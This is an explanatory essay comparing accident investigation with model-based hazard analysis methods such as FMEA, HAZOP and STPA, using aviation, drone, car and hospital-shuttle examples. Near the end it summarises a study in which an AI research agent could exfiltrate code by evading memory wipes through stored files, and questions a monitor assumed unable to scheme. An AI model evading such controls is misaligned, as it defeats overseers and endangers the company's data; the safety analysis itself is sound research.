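The list covers remote operation vaguely, partly because it is organised by type of system. The difficulty of communicating with distant operators appears under maritime systems, so a car company that read only the automotive entries could miss it. The entry also deals mainly with the link to shore and includes little about the remote operator's errors. If the group had stated the mechanism first and then listed the kinds of machine it might affect, the entry might have reached more of the people who needed it.

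In 2018, it was also hard to learn how a driverless car would behave after an impact, even from a varied set of accidents, because almost every automated car on public roads still had someone inside who could take over. A list of safety challenges drawn from accidents needs revision whenever developers remove a person or give a machine a new task.

This test can reveal challenges that the list omitted, but not ones that it included unnecessarily. The later accidents here do not include an attack on an autonomous ship, but that does not show that the group was wrong to list hostile adversaries at sea. The result also depends on which later accidents the analyst picks. Someone who picked only crashes with inattentive drivers would find no omissions in the list.

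### Accidents in other technologies

When a technology is too new to have had many accidents, analysts can study accidents involving older technologies instead. In *Could the Introduction of Assured Autonomy Change Accident Outcomes?*, Twomey, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) examined accident reports from air traffic control, aviation, highways and shipping. They considered what might have happened if an autonomous function had replaced or assisted the human operator, and found areas where it could have materially changed the outcome.

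This is a good way to find possible benefits, but accident reports mostly leave out the occasions on which operators prevented an accident. Suppose operators have 100 accidents in a year, and autonomous software would avoid 60 of them but fail in 80 other situations that operators now rescue without anyone writing a report. There would then be 40 + 80 = 120 accidents, although the software would have looked safer in a study of the original 100. Twomey and colleagues did consider how the functions would interact with operators and how engineers could assure them, which addresses part of the problem. An analyst looking for safety challenges could also ask what else the operator did on an ordinary day that the software would have to take over.

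In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding uses older military systems as stand-ins for autonomous ones and argues that many software accidents originate years before anyone uses the system. Armed forces often set software requirements at the start, leave contractors to build the software in a fixed sequence, and consult its future operators only near the end. As a result, confusing interfaces remain, developers miss ways in which operators will use the system, and known faults become too expensive to fix.

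In 1991, a Patriot air defence system failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 US soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Its software tracked targets less precisely the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but did not prioritise it because they doubted that soldiers would run the computer for long without restarting it.

Ding also examines the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, and later investigations identified problems with the navigation software. Ding contrasts this with the 2021 Kabul airlift, in which the military relied on software that developers had improved in repeated rounds. The contrast supports the theory, but an evacuation and a naval collision differ in so many ways that it can't show how much the development method affected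 the outcomes.

Ding's account applies only partly to Tempe. Uber could change its software and test it on the road throughout the project, rather than building it in one long sequence, so faster updates alone would not have solved its problem. But Uber did have the gap between developers and operators, because its operators knew how pedestrians really crossed and its software did not allow for it. In both cases, designers relied on a belief about use that the users could have corrected.

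Kroll and colleagues draw on disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the overdoses from the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. They argue that AI systems are less novel than many people assume, and that warning signs often existed but organisations failed to act on them. Therac-25 operators and regulators, for instance, discounted incidents because they trusted the machine's design too much.

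The parallel with Uber's slow review of near misses is convincing. However, Kroll and colleagues also say that constant rush, weak internal controls and a culture of "no bad news" are widespread in information technology. If so, many firms have these conditions without suffering a disaster, and an engineer who finds them in a particular firm can't infer how close it is to one. The lesson is more useful when the analyst connects the condition to a specific decision, such as a manager's choice to postpone the review of a near miss.

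The Boeing 737 MAX case shows how a poor analogy can lead to deaths. Boeing added a new subsystem to the airliner and argued to regulators that its success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety. But the subsystem differed in important ways in the airliner, Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, and fatal accidents followed. Boeing had not checked whether the conditions behind the earlier success still applied. An analyst can make the same mistake when applying lessons from a failure in one system to another.

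Such analogies are strongest when the mechanism does not depend on what is new about the technology. Organisational lessons often carry over, because a manager can ignore a warning about a learned network as easily as one about a rubber seal. Lessons about perception carry over less well, because a person who misreads a radar screen and a network that misclassifies a bicycle can fail for unrelated reasons. The analyst also has to check whether the conditions behind the original accident exist in the new system. To apply the lesson of Dhahran, a maker of warehouse robots could start by asking customers how long they leave the robots running between restarts, then run one for longer than that to see whether its position estimate drifts.

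## Hazard analysis from a model of the system

Engineers can base a hazard analysis on several kinds of model, such as a parts list, a description of a machine's tasks or a diagram of who controls what. The choice matters because analysts rarely find problems in something the model leaves out.

Suppose a company is designing a driverless shuttle for a large hospital site. At each stop the door opens, people get on and off, the door closes, and the driving computer gives the command "start moving". A light beam crosses the doorway at knee height, and the computer treats the doorway as clear after the beam has been unbroken for two seconds. A switch reports when the door has locked. A supervisor in a control room monitors several shuttles. The shuttle must not pull away while a passenger is boarding, and the engineers want to know how that could happen.

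### Ways the door sensor can fail

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a design could fail and work out what would follow. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini et al., 2014) notes that engineers typically do this late in development, when they have a detailed design, and often look for specific physical faults such as short circuits.

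Engineers often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and for detection (how hard it is to catch before it does harm). They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. An analyst might score the shuttle's light-beam sensor like this:

| Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
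| Signal arrives half a second late | Shuttle may start as someone steps in | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
| Dirty lens, so sensor always reports "blocked" | Shuttle stays at the stop | 3 | 8 | 4 | 96 |
| Sensor always reports "clear" | Shuttle may start with someone in the doorway | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |

The late signal ranks first, which seems reasonable because it is dangerous and a quick test might not reveal it. But the dirty lens, which only makes people wait, outranks a fault that could kill someone.

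The scores only put outcomes in order. A severity of 10 is worse than a 5, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. If the company scored a death as 15 instead of 10, death would still be the worst outcome on the scale, but the product for the "clear" fault would rise to 120 and overtake the dirty lens. The same would happen if an engineer scored detection as 5 instead of 4. A harmless rattle with scores of 2, 5 and 8 would get 80, the same as the potentially fatal fault. Engineers can avoid the worst of this by dealing with every failure that could kill someone before they look at the products.

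FMEA also considers failures one at a time. To study combinations, engineers can draw a fault tree, which starts from an event such as the shuttle moving with someone in the doorway and branches down to the failures that could together cause it. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, objects that analysts have no systematic way to find the causes they put in the tree. One tree for an aircraft collision warning included the warning never appearing and the air traffic controller taking it for a false alarm, but omitted the controller not seeing it.

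### Guide words for "start moving"

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for process plants. A team takes each flow in the plant and applies a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", to imagine how the flow might depart from what the designers intended. For example, "more" applied to pressure means high pressure. The team then discusses the causes and consequences of each departure, without trying to calculate probabilities.

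A team can also apply guide words to a command. Downes and Chung, in *Hazards in Advising Autonomy*, did this for an uncrewed aircraft's command to avoid another aircraft. Under "omission", they considered an aircraft that fails to detect the other one and so never turns away. To address this, they required the aircraft to stay at least 500 feet away horizontally and not to rely on air traffic control to prevent a collision.

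For the shuttle's "start moving" command, a team might produce the following table.

| Guide word | Departure from the intention | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The shuttle stays when it should leave | Passengers force the door and step into traffic |
| Commission | The shuttle starts when it should wait | A passenger in the doorway falls |
| Early | The shuttle starts before the door has locked | The door slides open on a bend |
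| Late | The shuttle starts several seconds after the last check of the doorway | Someone has stepped in since |
| More | The shuttle pulls away too hard | A standing passenger falls |
| Less | The shuttle creeps away | A passenger does not notice the movement and steps on |
| Reverse | The shuttle rolls backwards | It hits someone crossing behind it |
| Conflicting | "Open door" arrives at the same moment | The door opens as the shuttle moves |

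"Less" shows why the list helps. Most engineers would consider a gentle start safe, and might not think about its dangers unless they had to fill in that row.

The results depend on who does the analysis. Downes and Chung cite advice for air traffic services that a team should have five to seven people, including a leader, a recorder and users of the system. A team analysing the hospital shuttle might include a porter and a wheelchair user.

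A HAZOP team looks for departures from the design, so it can miss a danger in the design itself. If the designers have decided that a doorway is empty once its sensor beam has been unbroken for two seconds, a shuttle that leaves after two seconds is following the design, and the team may not notice that someone could still be in the doorway.

These older methods remain in use. In a presentation from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, Chambers (2025) proposed adapting HAZOP, fault trees and a version of FMEA to industrial systems that use AI, partly so that traditional engineers could work on them alongside AI specialists.

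### The four steps of STPA

According to Thomas, most accidents involving software come from incomplete or flawed requirements, which an analyst looking for broken parts tends to overlook. Analysts who use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the counterpart of CAST, look for inadequate control instead.

They start by agreeing on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the shuttle, the main loss (L-1) is death or injury. Two of the hazards could be:

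- H-1: The shuttle moves while a person is boarding or leaving. [L-1]
- H-2: The shuttle stands in the path of another vehicle. [L-1]

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to avoid the word "unsafe" when they describe a hazard, because it does not specify what to prevent. They suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. The analyst then restates each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, such as "the shuttle must not move while a person is boarding or leaving". A further constraint is that if the shuttle does move during that time, something must detect this and stop it. At this stage the analyst does not specify a solution, such as a second light beam, because that could stop the team from considering a better one.

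The second step is to draw the control structure.

| Controller | What it controls | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Company managers | The timetable and the number of shuttles per supervisor | Reports of delays and injuries |
| Supervisor | Whether a shuttle pauses or continues | Video and alarms |
| Driving computer | The door, brakes and motor | Light beam, door-lock switch and wheel sensors |

Each controller also has a process model, which is its current picture of whatever it controls. The computer's model might be three stored values: doorway clear, door locked, wheels stopped. The supervisor forms a model by glancing at one screen among several.

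In the third step, the analyst goes through the commands and looks for *unsafe control actions*, of which there are four types.

| Type | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving a command | The computer does not give "start moving" when the shuttle has stopped on a tram crossing and a tram is coming | H-2 |
| Giving a command | The computer gives "start moving" while a passenger is boarding | H-1 |
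| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The computer gives "start moving" before "close door", with people still getting on | H-1 |
| Stopping it too soon or continuing it too long | The computer stops giving "hold brakes" on a slope before the last passenger is aboard | H-1 |

The last type applies only to commands that continue for some time, so the example uses the brakes. Every entry includes the circumstances, since "start moving" is dangerous only in some of them. The tram crossing shows why the engineers can't make the shuttle wait in every uncertain situation.

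The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could occur. The analyst also looks for ways a correct command might have no effect. For example, the computer may keep giving "hold brakes" while worn brakes let the shuttle roll. The loss scenarios also include the sensor faults from the FMEA, which might cause the computer to give "start moving" at the wrong time.

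### An accident with no broken parts

A blind passenger might board with a guide dog that jumps in first. The passenger, with the lead looped round one wrist, is still on the kerb, feeling for the handrail. The lead hangs above the light beam, so nothing breaks the beam for two seconds, and the door closes. Its rubber edges don't respond to anything thinner than a finger, because otherwise creases in the rubber would keep reopening the door. The switch correctly signals that the door has locked. The computer then gives the "start moving" command, and the shuttle drags the passenger along the kerb.

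Every component has worked as specified. The mistake is in the specification, which treats an unbroken beam and a locked door as proof that nobody is boarding. An FMEA of the sensor would not include this accident because the sensor did not fail. Once the engineers have found the scenario, they might add a camera that covers the kerb, or make the door edges sensitive to a pull.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives a similar example from spaceflight. A lander's legs vibrated as they deployed, and the computer received a signal that the craft had touched down, although it was still in the air. The computer switched off the thrusters, which would have been correct on the ground, and the lander crashed.

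The four steps do not guarantee that an analyst will think of the dog's lead. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (Innes, Ireland and colleagues, 2023) quotes Leveson's own book, which describes the process of finding scenarios as "the usual 'magic' one that creates the contents of a fault tree". *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, intended to help newcomers who get stuck and to let reviewers check for gaps.

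### Looking beyond the planned task

In 2011, Dogramadzi and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory met a related difficulty when they analysed a design for a robot waiter. They spent six sessions applying guide words to tasks such as picking up a drink. They found many internal faults, but their discussion kept turning to what the robot might run into. The guide words did not prompt them to consider whether a robot crossing a café too fast would hit a chair or a child.

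Dogramadzi and colleagues concluded that the café robot had two kinds of tasks. Its "mission tasks" were taking orders and delivering drinks. Its "non-mission tasks" were everything else it had to cope with because it was in a café, and these might well make up most of what it did. A driverless train on a fenced track has few non-mission tasks. The researchers suggested measuring a machine's autonomy by how many of these tasks it must handle without help.

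Their answer was environmental survey hazard analysis, in which the analyst starts with the surroundings and works through a fixed set of categories. The examples here are for the shuttle.

| Group | Categories | Examples at a shuttle stop |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Areas, surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, anything else | Ice, an unusually high kerb, low sun shining into the sensor |
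| Obstacles and simple objects | Points, lines, surfaces, volumes | A dog's lead, a sheet of glass, a runaway suitcase |
| Agents | Automatic machines, autonomous machines, animals, people | A car park barrier, a delivery robot, a guide dog, a child reaching for a ball under the shuttle |

For each item, the analyst records how the shuttle would normally interact with it, how that could go wrong, the consequence and a safety measure. The odd-looking category of "lines" helps because an analyst who has to name line-shaped things at a bus stop has a fair chance of thinking of a dog's lead.

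In an early trial, four people spent less than two hours analysing the robot waiter. They noticed that it could slip on spilled drinks or broken glass and fall on someone, or lose track of its position. They also found the worksheet confusing, ignored one of its columns and needed the researchers' help to finish.

In *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021) reported that later workshops had gone well, though most participants were robotics researchers and students, not safety engineers. They acknowledged that nobody had proved the categories complete, and were looking for a more formal classification. Even a more formal classification would not give an analyst a complete list of objects. The category "animals" covers guide dogs, for example, but the analyst still has to think of a guide dog and of what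 its owner might be holding.

### Air taxis and long lists

STPA can produce more results than a team can use. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses electric air taxis that would take off and land vertically, with a pilot on board and no autonomous flight functions. Its example is a flight from London Heliport to Silverstone Aerodrome. The analysis concentrates on the organisations around the aircraft, including the regulator, air traffic control, the operator and the landing sites, and does not examine the aircraft's design. It uses five control structures, two for the preparations and one each for take-off, cruise and landing.

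| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 317 |
| Unsafe control actions given high priority | 110 |
| Causal factors in the loss scenarios for those 110 | 377 |
| Requirements proposed in response | 432 |
| Distinct high-priority requirements | 124 |
| Requirements missing from existing rules and procedures | 56 |

In one scenario, an air traffic controller clears the air taxi to continue although another aircraft is close by. The other aircraft has strayed from its flight plan, and neither the controller nor the air taxi's crew knows this. The researchers noticed that the controller had no feedback about such deviations, and proposed automatic alerts.

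The team wrote scenarios for only about a third of the unsafe control actions. If the other 207 had as many causal factors each, the team would have about 700 more factors to examine. The 56 gaps are also a matter of expert opinion, and in some reviews a single person represented a whole organisation. Of those gaps, 27 also apply to existing helicopters, which have flown for decades without the missing rules. Either some of the gaps matter less than the experts thought, or pilots and controllers have been making up for them in ways nobody wrote down.

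How the team chose the 110 therefore matters a great deal, and *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The team gave each unsafe control action a severity from 1 to 20 and multiplied it by a number from 1 to 6 for the controller's place in the hierarchy, with 6 for the regulator at the top and 1 for the pilot. Separately, experts scored each action for disruption, criticality, difficulty of detection, effect on other organisations, and whether existing rules already dealt with it. The team then plotted the two results on a grid with five levels of priority and selected the actions in the top two.

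The multiplication has much the same weakness as the risk priority number. A late landing request from a pilot descending towards a busy aerodrome in poor visibility could cause deaths, but it scores 20 × 1 = 20. A late certificate from a regulator disrupts a flight and loses the operator business, and it scores 12 × 6 = 72. The experts considered the pilot's error more urgent, which partly corrects the ranking on the grid. El Badaoui and colleagues accept that a single number for each controller may misrepresent the effect of particular commands.

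Two of the experts who scored the unsafe control actions put the same pair in opposite orders. To deal with such differences, the researchers had a computer vary every score at random by up to 10%, 1,000 times, and averaged the resulting ranks. This mainly shows whether small errors would change the ranking, though the researchers say it makes the ranking more objective. Most of the scores were on a three-point scale, so experts who disagreed differed by at least a whole point, far more than 10%. The averaging also doesn't correct the score of an expert who has misunderstood a hazard.

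### Testing assumptions by simulation

Some loss scenarios depend on an assumption about the surroundings that engineers can test in a simulator before building the machine. Innes and colleagues demonstrated this with a car whose doors should be locked if and only if the car is moving. The software infers movement from sensors that send pulses while the wheels turn. It locks the doors when the pulses arrive and unlocks them when they stop.

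For that rule to meet the requirement, three things must be true:

1. The sensors send pulses exactly when the wheels turn.
2. The doors lock exactly when the software signals them to.
3. The wheels turn exactly when the car moves.

The first two assumptions can be false only if a component has failed, but the third can be false while every component works. Innes and colleagues wrote the argument in formal logic, showed that it fails without the third assumption, and then used the CARLA driving simulator to find out whether that assumption could realistically be false. They considered eight physical quantities, including road friction, tyre friction and wheel speed. The assumption was false when a moving car reached a stretch of road where the friction coefficient fell from 1.0 to 0.5 or less. The car skidded without its wheels turning, so the software would have unlocked the doors.

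The hospital shuttle could have the same flaw. If its wheels lock on ice as it approaches a stop, the computer may register that the shuttle has stopped and open the door while the shuttle is still sliding along the kerb. A passenger could then step on or off a moving shuttle even though the computer never gave the "start moving" command, on which the engineers had spent most of their effort.

Innes and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept. They linked the logic to the simulator by hand, ignored delays between signals and actions, and left engineers to judge whether a simulated scenario was plausible. They also noted that their example was closely related to a real airliner accident in Warsaw, so they had a good idea of what to look for.

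Harper and Caleb-Solly suggest using environmental surveys to choose what to simulate, with at least one test for each hazard. They also warn that no simulator reproduces the world exactly. If a rare event never occurs in the tests, engineers cannot tell whether it is rare or the simulator cannot produce it. For example, a simulator that included ice but no dogs might show the shuttle sliding, but it could never show a dog's lead getting trapped in the door.

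## What accident analysis and modelling each find and miss

The engineers designing the hospital shuttle could discover in a simulator that it might open its door while sliding on ice. If they studied only accidents, they would learn this only after a vehicle had skidded with its door open and an investigator had worked out why. However, the design team may never think of a guide dog's lead getting caught in the door, while an investigator who found one there would almost certainly recognise the hazard.

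| | Accident analysis | Hazard analysis from a model |
|---|---|---|
| When engineers can use it | After an accident or incident, in their own system or a similar one | From the first sketch onwards, and again after each change |
| What it needs | Recorded data, access to people and documents, often a year or more | A description of the system, people who know how it will be used, time to work through long lists |
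| Causes it reveals best | Combinations that really happened, including habits and pressures that no design document mentions | Component faults, unsafe commands and missing feedback, including combinations that have never occurred |
| Blind spots | New designs, rare patterns, unreported near misses, causes that left no trace | Anything the model omits or wrongly takes for granted |
| Confidence it gives | Near certainty that one path to harm exists, but little about its frequency or about other paths | Good evidence that analysts considered the paths they listed, but no proof that the list is complete |

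One well-investigated accident can refute a claim that a system will never cause a certain kind of harm, but even a hundred can't show that the remaining risks are small. A hazard analysis can support a claim that engineers have dealt with every danger they know about, but there may be many others they don't know about.

### Assumptions that accidents expose

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s. The engines tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which adjusted the tail to bring the nose down without pilot action. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Lala, 2019) presents MCAS as a lesson for makers of self-driving cars because it worked autonomously and with full authority.

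On each flight, MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measured the angle. A single activation moved the tail's stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second for 9.3 seconds, about 2.5 degrees in all. If the sensor reading was still wrong five seconds later, MCAS activated again, and kept doing so until someone switched it off. Lala describes a faulty sensor causing MCAS to push an aircraft's nose down repeatedly for four and a half minutes. The crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019 killed 346 people.

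Pilots could disable MCAS with cut-out switches, and Boeing's hazard assessment assumed that they would recognise and correct an unwanted nose-down movement within seconds. When the NTSB reviewed this assumption in 2019, it found that Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by reproducing the movement, but not the false sensor reading that would cause it. The pilots therefore did not face the stall warning or the alerts about conflicting speed and altitude readings that the false reading could set off in a real aircraft.

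Boeing knew that it was relying on pilots, but it seems to have overlooked that this reliance assumed the fault would occur without other alarms. Such an assumption can affect much of a hazard analysis. An analyst who expects crews to correct a fault within seconds will give it a modest severity score and may then consider a single sensor good enough.

A warning light was supposed to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Boeing learned in 2017 that the light was defective, but put off the repair until 2020 because a company safety review had found that the missing alert did not make the aircraft less safe. That finding also depends on what pilots can work out in an emergency.

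After the first crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator reminded pilots of the procedure for stopping an unwanted stabiliser movement, and airlines kept flying the MAX. Its safety still depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem in time, and the second crash followed less than five months after the first.

The British Army's Watchkeeper provides a second test. This surveillance drone could take off, follow a route and land by itself while a crew supervised it from the ground. Five Watchkeepers crashed between 2014 and 2018, and losses far exceeded what the safety analysis had predicted.

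Engineers can use a count of losses to check a prediction even before they know why the aircraft crashed. If losses are independent and an analysis predicts an average of λ losses for the hours flown, the chance of exactly k losses is e^(−λ)λ^k/k!. The table uses this formula with three illustrative predictions, none of them Watchkeeper's own.

| Predicted losses for the hours flown | Chance of five or more |
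|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 5% |

An engineer who had predicted one loss and then saw five would have to abandon the prediction or argue that the losses were not independent. That argument is plausible, since two Watchkeepers crashed into the sea within two months of each other in 2017. But the prediction would still be flawed, because a good analysis should also allow for failures with a shared cause.

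Individual crashes give some idea of what the analysts overlooked, which the count does not show. In October 2014, a Watchkeeper's software registered a touchdown in west Wales while the aircraft was still in the air, and the aircraft pitched down and crashed. The crew had overridden some of the software's checks so that the aircraft could land in poor conditions. In June 2018, at the same airfield, a Watchkeeper's software failed to register a real touchdown, and the aircraft began to climb for another attempt. The crew cut the engine when they saw it leave the runway, but it was already airborne again and came down in a tree.

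A prediction that only adds up the failure rates of engines, radios and control surfaces would leave out both sequences, because they depended on the software's record of whether the aircraft had landed and on what people did when a landing looked difficult. A crew with a drone circling in bad weather has a good reason to switch off the software's checks, which an analyst may assume are always on.

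### Combinations that have never occurred

Accident analysis exposed the flaw in the 737 MAX assessment only after people had died. For some equipment, engineers could never learn enough by waiting for failures. Lala describes a fault-tolerant computer whose designers aimed to show a failure probability below 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is one failure in ten billion hours, or more than a million years of continuous running. The designers relied on Markov models, which calculate how a system moves between states such as "all processors working" and "one processor failed". They also introduced faults into the hardware to measure how well it recovered. The resulting figure covers only the failures that the designers put in the model, but ordinary testing could not have produced it.

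Modelling can also cover patterns that are missing from accident records. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, developed software to work out which machines, programs and people are responsible when a group of robots causes harm. To make their test cases realistic, they compiled 42 public records of robot accidents, mostly from US workplace safety agencies, and sorted them by pattern of causes.

| Pattern | Records |
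|---|---|
| One wrong command | 11 |
| A missing safeguard, such as power left on or an absent supervisor | 11 |
| A machine starting unexpectedly during maintenance | 7 |
| One cause overtaken by another, or a defeated protection | 6 |
| A mixture of failures that were all necessary | 6 |
| An error passed along a chain of command | 1 |
| Two or more causes, each sufficient alone | 0 |

The last row describes redundant causes. Suppose two planning programs in the warehouse each tell a robot to speed up, and either command alone would have been enough to break the worker's ankle. An investigator may test each command by asking whether the accident would have happened without it. The answer is yes both times, so by this test neither command was a cause.

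Du and Chen avoid this result by looking for the smallest set of causes whose removal would have prevented the harm. Here the set contains both commands, and each gets a responsibility of 1/2. If both commands had been necessary, removing either would have prevented the accident, and each would get a responsibility of 1. Responsibility measures how much the outcome depended on each cause, not each cause's share of the blame, so the values do not have to add up to 1.

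Whether an accident requires several faults together or any one of them affects what engineers should repair. Suppose two independent faults each have a 1% chance of occurring on a given day. If an accident requires both, its probability that day is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, and fixing either fault reduces it to zero. If either fault is enough, the probability is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, and fixing one still leaves 1%. Engineers who have learned only from accidents in which every cause was necessary could wrongly expect one repair to be enough.

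None of the 42 records contains redundant causes, but this does not show that such causes are rare. If the records were 42 independent accidents chosen at random, redundant causes could still be present in up to about 7% of all accidents, at 95% confidence. The true uncertainty is greater, because some of the records are classifications of accident types and one is an analysis of 41 deaths.

Investigators may also miss redundant causes, because someone who finds a command that fully explains an injury has little reason to search for another. Even a complete log may not be enough to identify a redundant cause. Du and Chen constructed pairs of cases with identical command logs. In each pair, the second command reached a robot's motors in one case, and a lock stopped it in the other. An investigator would need physical evidence to tell the two cases apart.

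Du and Chen took the idea of redundant causes from law and the theory of causation and built it into a simulator. They generated 1,002 incidents by varying features such as the number of redundant causes, the length of the chain of command and whether a supervisor failed to act. Of these, 579 ended in harm. Simulation let the researchers study such incidents without anyone being injured, but the simulated frequencies do not measure how often such accidents happen in real warehouses.

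The accident records also showed the danger of machines that start unexpectedly during maintenance, the most common fatal pattern in the US analysis of 41 deaths. Du and Chen tested their software on this pattern. In their version, every command given is proper, and the only breach is that nobody stopped the machine before a worker went in. A modeller who checks commands one by one could easily approve them all, although both guide words and STPA include a prompt for a missing command.

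A language model used to analyse accident reports may give a culprit when there is none. Du and Chen tested language models on 300 simulated accidents for which nobody was responsible and got a culprit every time, even though the instructions allowed the answer "none". These were older open models, and newer ones may do better, but a company should test its own model on accidents of this kind before relying on the causes it lists.

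Waiting to learn from accidents is hardest to defend when a single accident could cause enormous or irreversible harm. Some researchers fear such harm from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that developers' published safety frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but describe no systematic way to identify hazards.

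Mylius applied STPA to a published outline of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside the company that built it. The agent might try to send out confidential code, and one safeguard is to wipe its memory between tasks. Mylius examined the agent's commands one at a time and found that it could get around this safeguard by storing information in the company's files and reading it again after the wipe. The developers can now guard against this before any code is stolen.

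The analysis also describes the weaker AI model that monitors the agent as "not capable of scheming/deception". Accidents tend to expose assumptions of this kind. This one may well be true, but an analyst who accepts it will not write scenarios in which the monitor deceives anyone. It is also hard to judge how many important scenarios are missing, because there is no record of accidents to compare against.

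Mylius recommends STPA as a complement to developers' existing safeguards and gives some evidence that the work is manageable. In a pilot study at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months used it to examine the reliability of a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That judgement was made in hindsight, and it is easier to connect a defect to a known incident than to pick it out of a long list beforehand. Still, the study took little staff time for a company of Google's size. Mylius also expects language models to take over part of the work, though experts would still have to decide which results matter.

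### Trials of hazard analysis methods

*STPA Primer* claims that STPA identifies a superset of the causes that other techniques identify. If that held in practice, engineers could stop using FMEA and fault trees without missing any causes those methods would find.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, cast doubt on this. They applied both methods to the same forward collision avoidance system for cars. Both found most types of hazard, but FMEA found more component failures and STPA more software errors. The results of a single case study depend heavily on who does the analysis, and a more experienced team might have found everything with STPA. But most companies have ordinary teams, and for them the safer conclusion is that each method can catch problems the other misses.

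A controlled experiment gives STPA more support. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 bachelor's and master's students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning. STPA led to a wider variety of software safety requirements, but took longer for people with little or no experience of it. Professionals might work faster. A wider variety of requirements also will not necessarily prevent more accidents.

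*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favours STPA, here over functional hazard analysis, which considers what would happen if each function of a system failed. It compares the two methods on the process of analysis, the treatment of interactions between systems and the criteria for good requirements. These are sensible standards, but STPA's inventors designed it to deal with interactions, which gives it an advantage on the second.

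In *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, Sun and Li (2021; in print 2022) considered four methods for automatic emergency braking, which warns a driver of a likely collision and then brakes. FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, examines how ordinary variations in several activities can combine to cause trouble. Sun and Li used a theory of why people accept and use new technology to evaluate whether the methods suit the makers of autonomous vehicles. They did not evaluate how many real hazards each method would catch, but suitability still matters because a thorough method does little good if engineers avoid it. They also discuss combining the four methods.

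To test which methods detect real dangers, researchers need a known accident that the analysts don't know about, so that hindsight can't guide them. The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the electricity industry, ran such a trial on a nuclear plant's high-pressure coolant injection system. Thomas describes it in *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis* as a blind study of which methods could identify the accident.

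Leveson, who developed STPA, has reported that it was the only method that found the event, but one event is a very small test. If five equally good methods each had an independent 30% chance of finding it, exactly one would succeed 36% of the time, and its supporters might wrongly conclude that it was better than the others. The institute's wider research concluded that no single method could deal with all the hazards of digital control systems, and engineers have since developed a procedure that combines STPA with fault trees.

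These trials compare one modelling method with another, so they don't settle how modelling compares with accident analysis. A fair trial might use a fleet of vehicles with ten years of accident records. One team would study a varied set of accidents from the first five years, while another analysed a model of the vehicles as they were at the end of that period. Each team would list the safety challenges it found, and judges who did not know which team had written which list would compare both with the accidents of the next five years. The judges would also count the entries that matched no accident, because a long and vague enough list would match almost any accident.

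Engineers who apply both methods to one system can use the overlap to estimate how many problems neither method found. Suppose accident analysis finds 20 distinct problems, modelling finds 30, and 12 of these are the same. Modelling therefore found 12 of the 20 problems known from accidents, or 60%. If it found the same share of all problems, there would be 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 in total. The two lists contain 38 distinct problems, which leaves about 12 that neither method found.

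Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The calculation assumes that a problem missing from one list is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. This is doubtful for safety problems. A danger that has never hurt anyone will not be on the accident list, and it is also harder for modellers to imagine because it is obscure, so the number of problems missed by both methods is probably higher than 12.

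### Bad modelling, or a limit of modelling?

Defenders of modelling can argue that Boeing did it badly. Lala calls the MCAS sensor a single point of failure, which an ordinary FMEA could have found. An STPA analyst who asked what would happen if MCAS kept giving its command for too long would soon have reached the repeated activations. Engineers also did not need a crash to think of the software changes that Lala reported Boeing was making in 2019: using both sensors, not repeating the command after pilots had countered it, and leaving pilots with enough control to overcome it.

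Much the same applies to the Watchkeeper drone. Engineers already knew that software could misjudge when a vehicle had landed, as in the spaceflight example where a lander's computer switched off the thrusters too early. An analyst who knew of that case had good reason to ask what a drone would do after a false touchdown signal.

This defence works after every accident, because once investigators have explained a crash, anyone can describe the line that the analysts should have written. But if we call every omission bad modelling, no accident could count as evidence of a limit in modelling itself.

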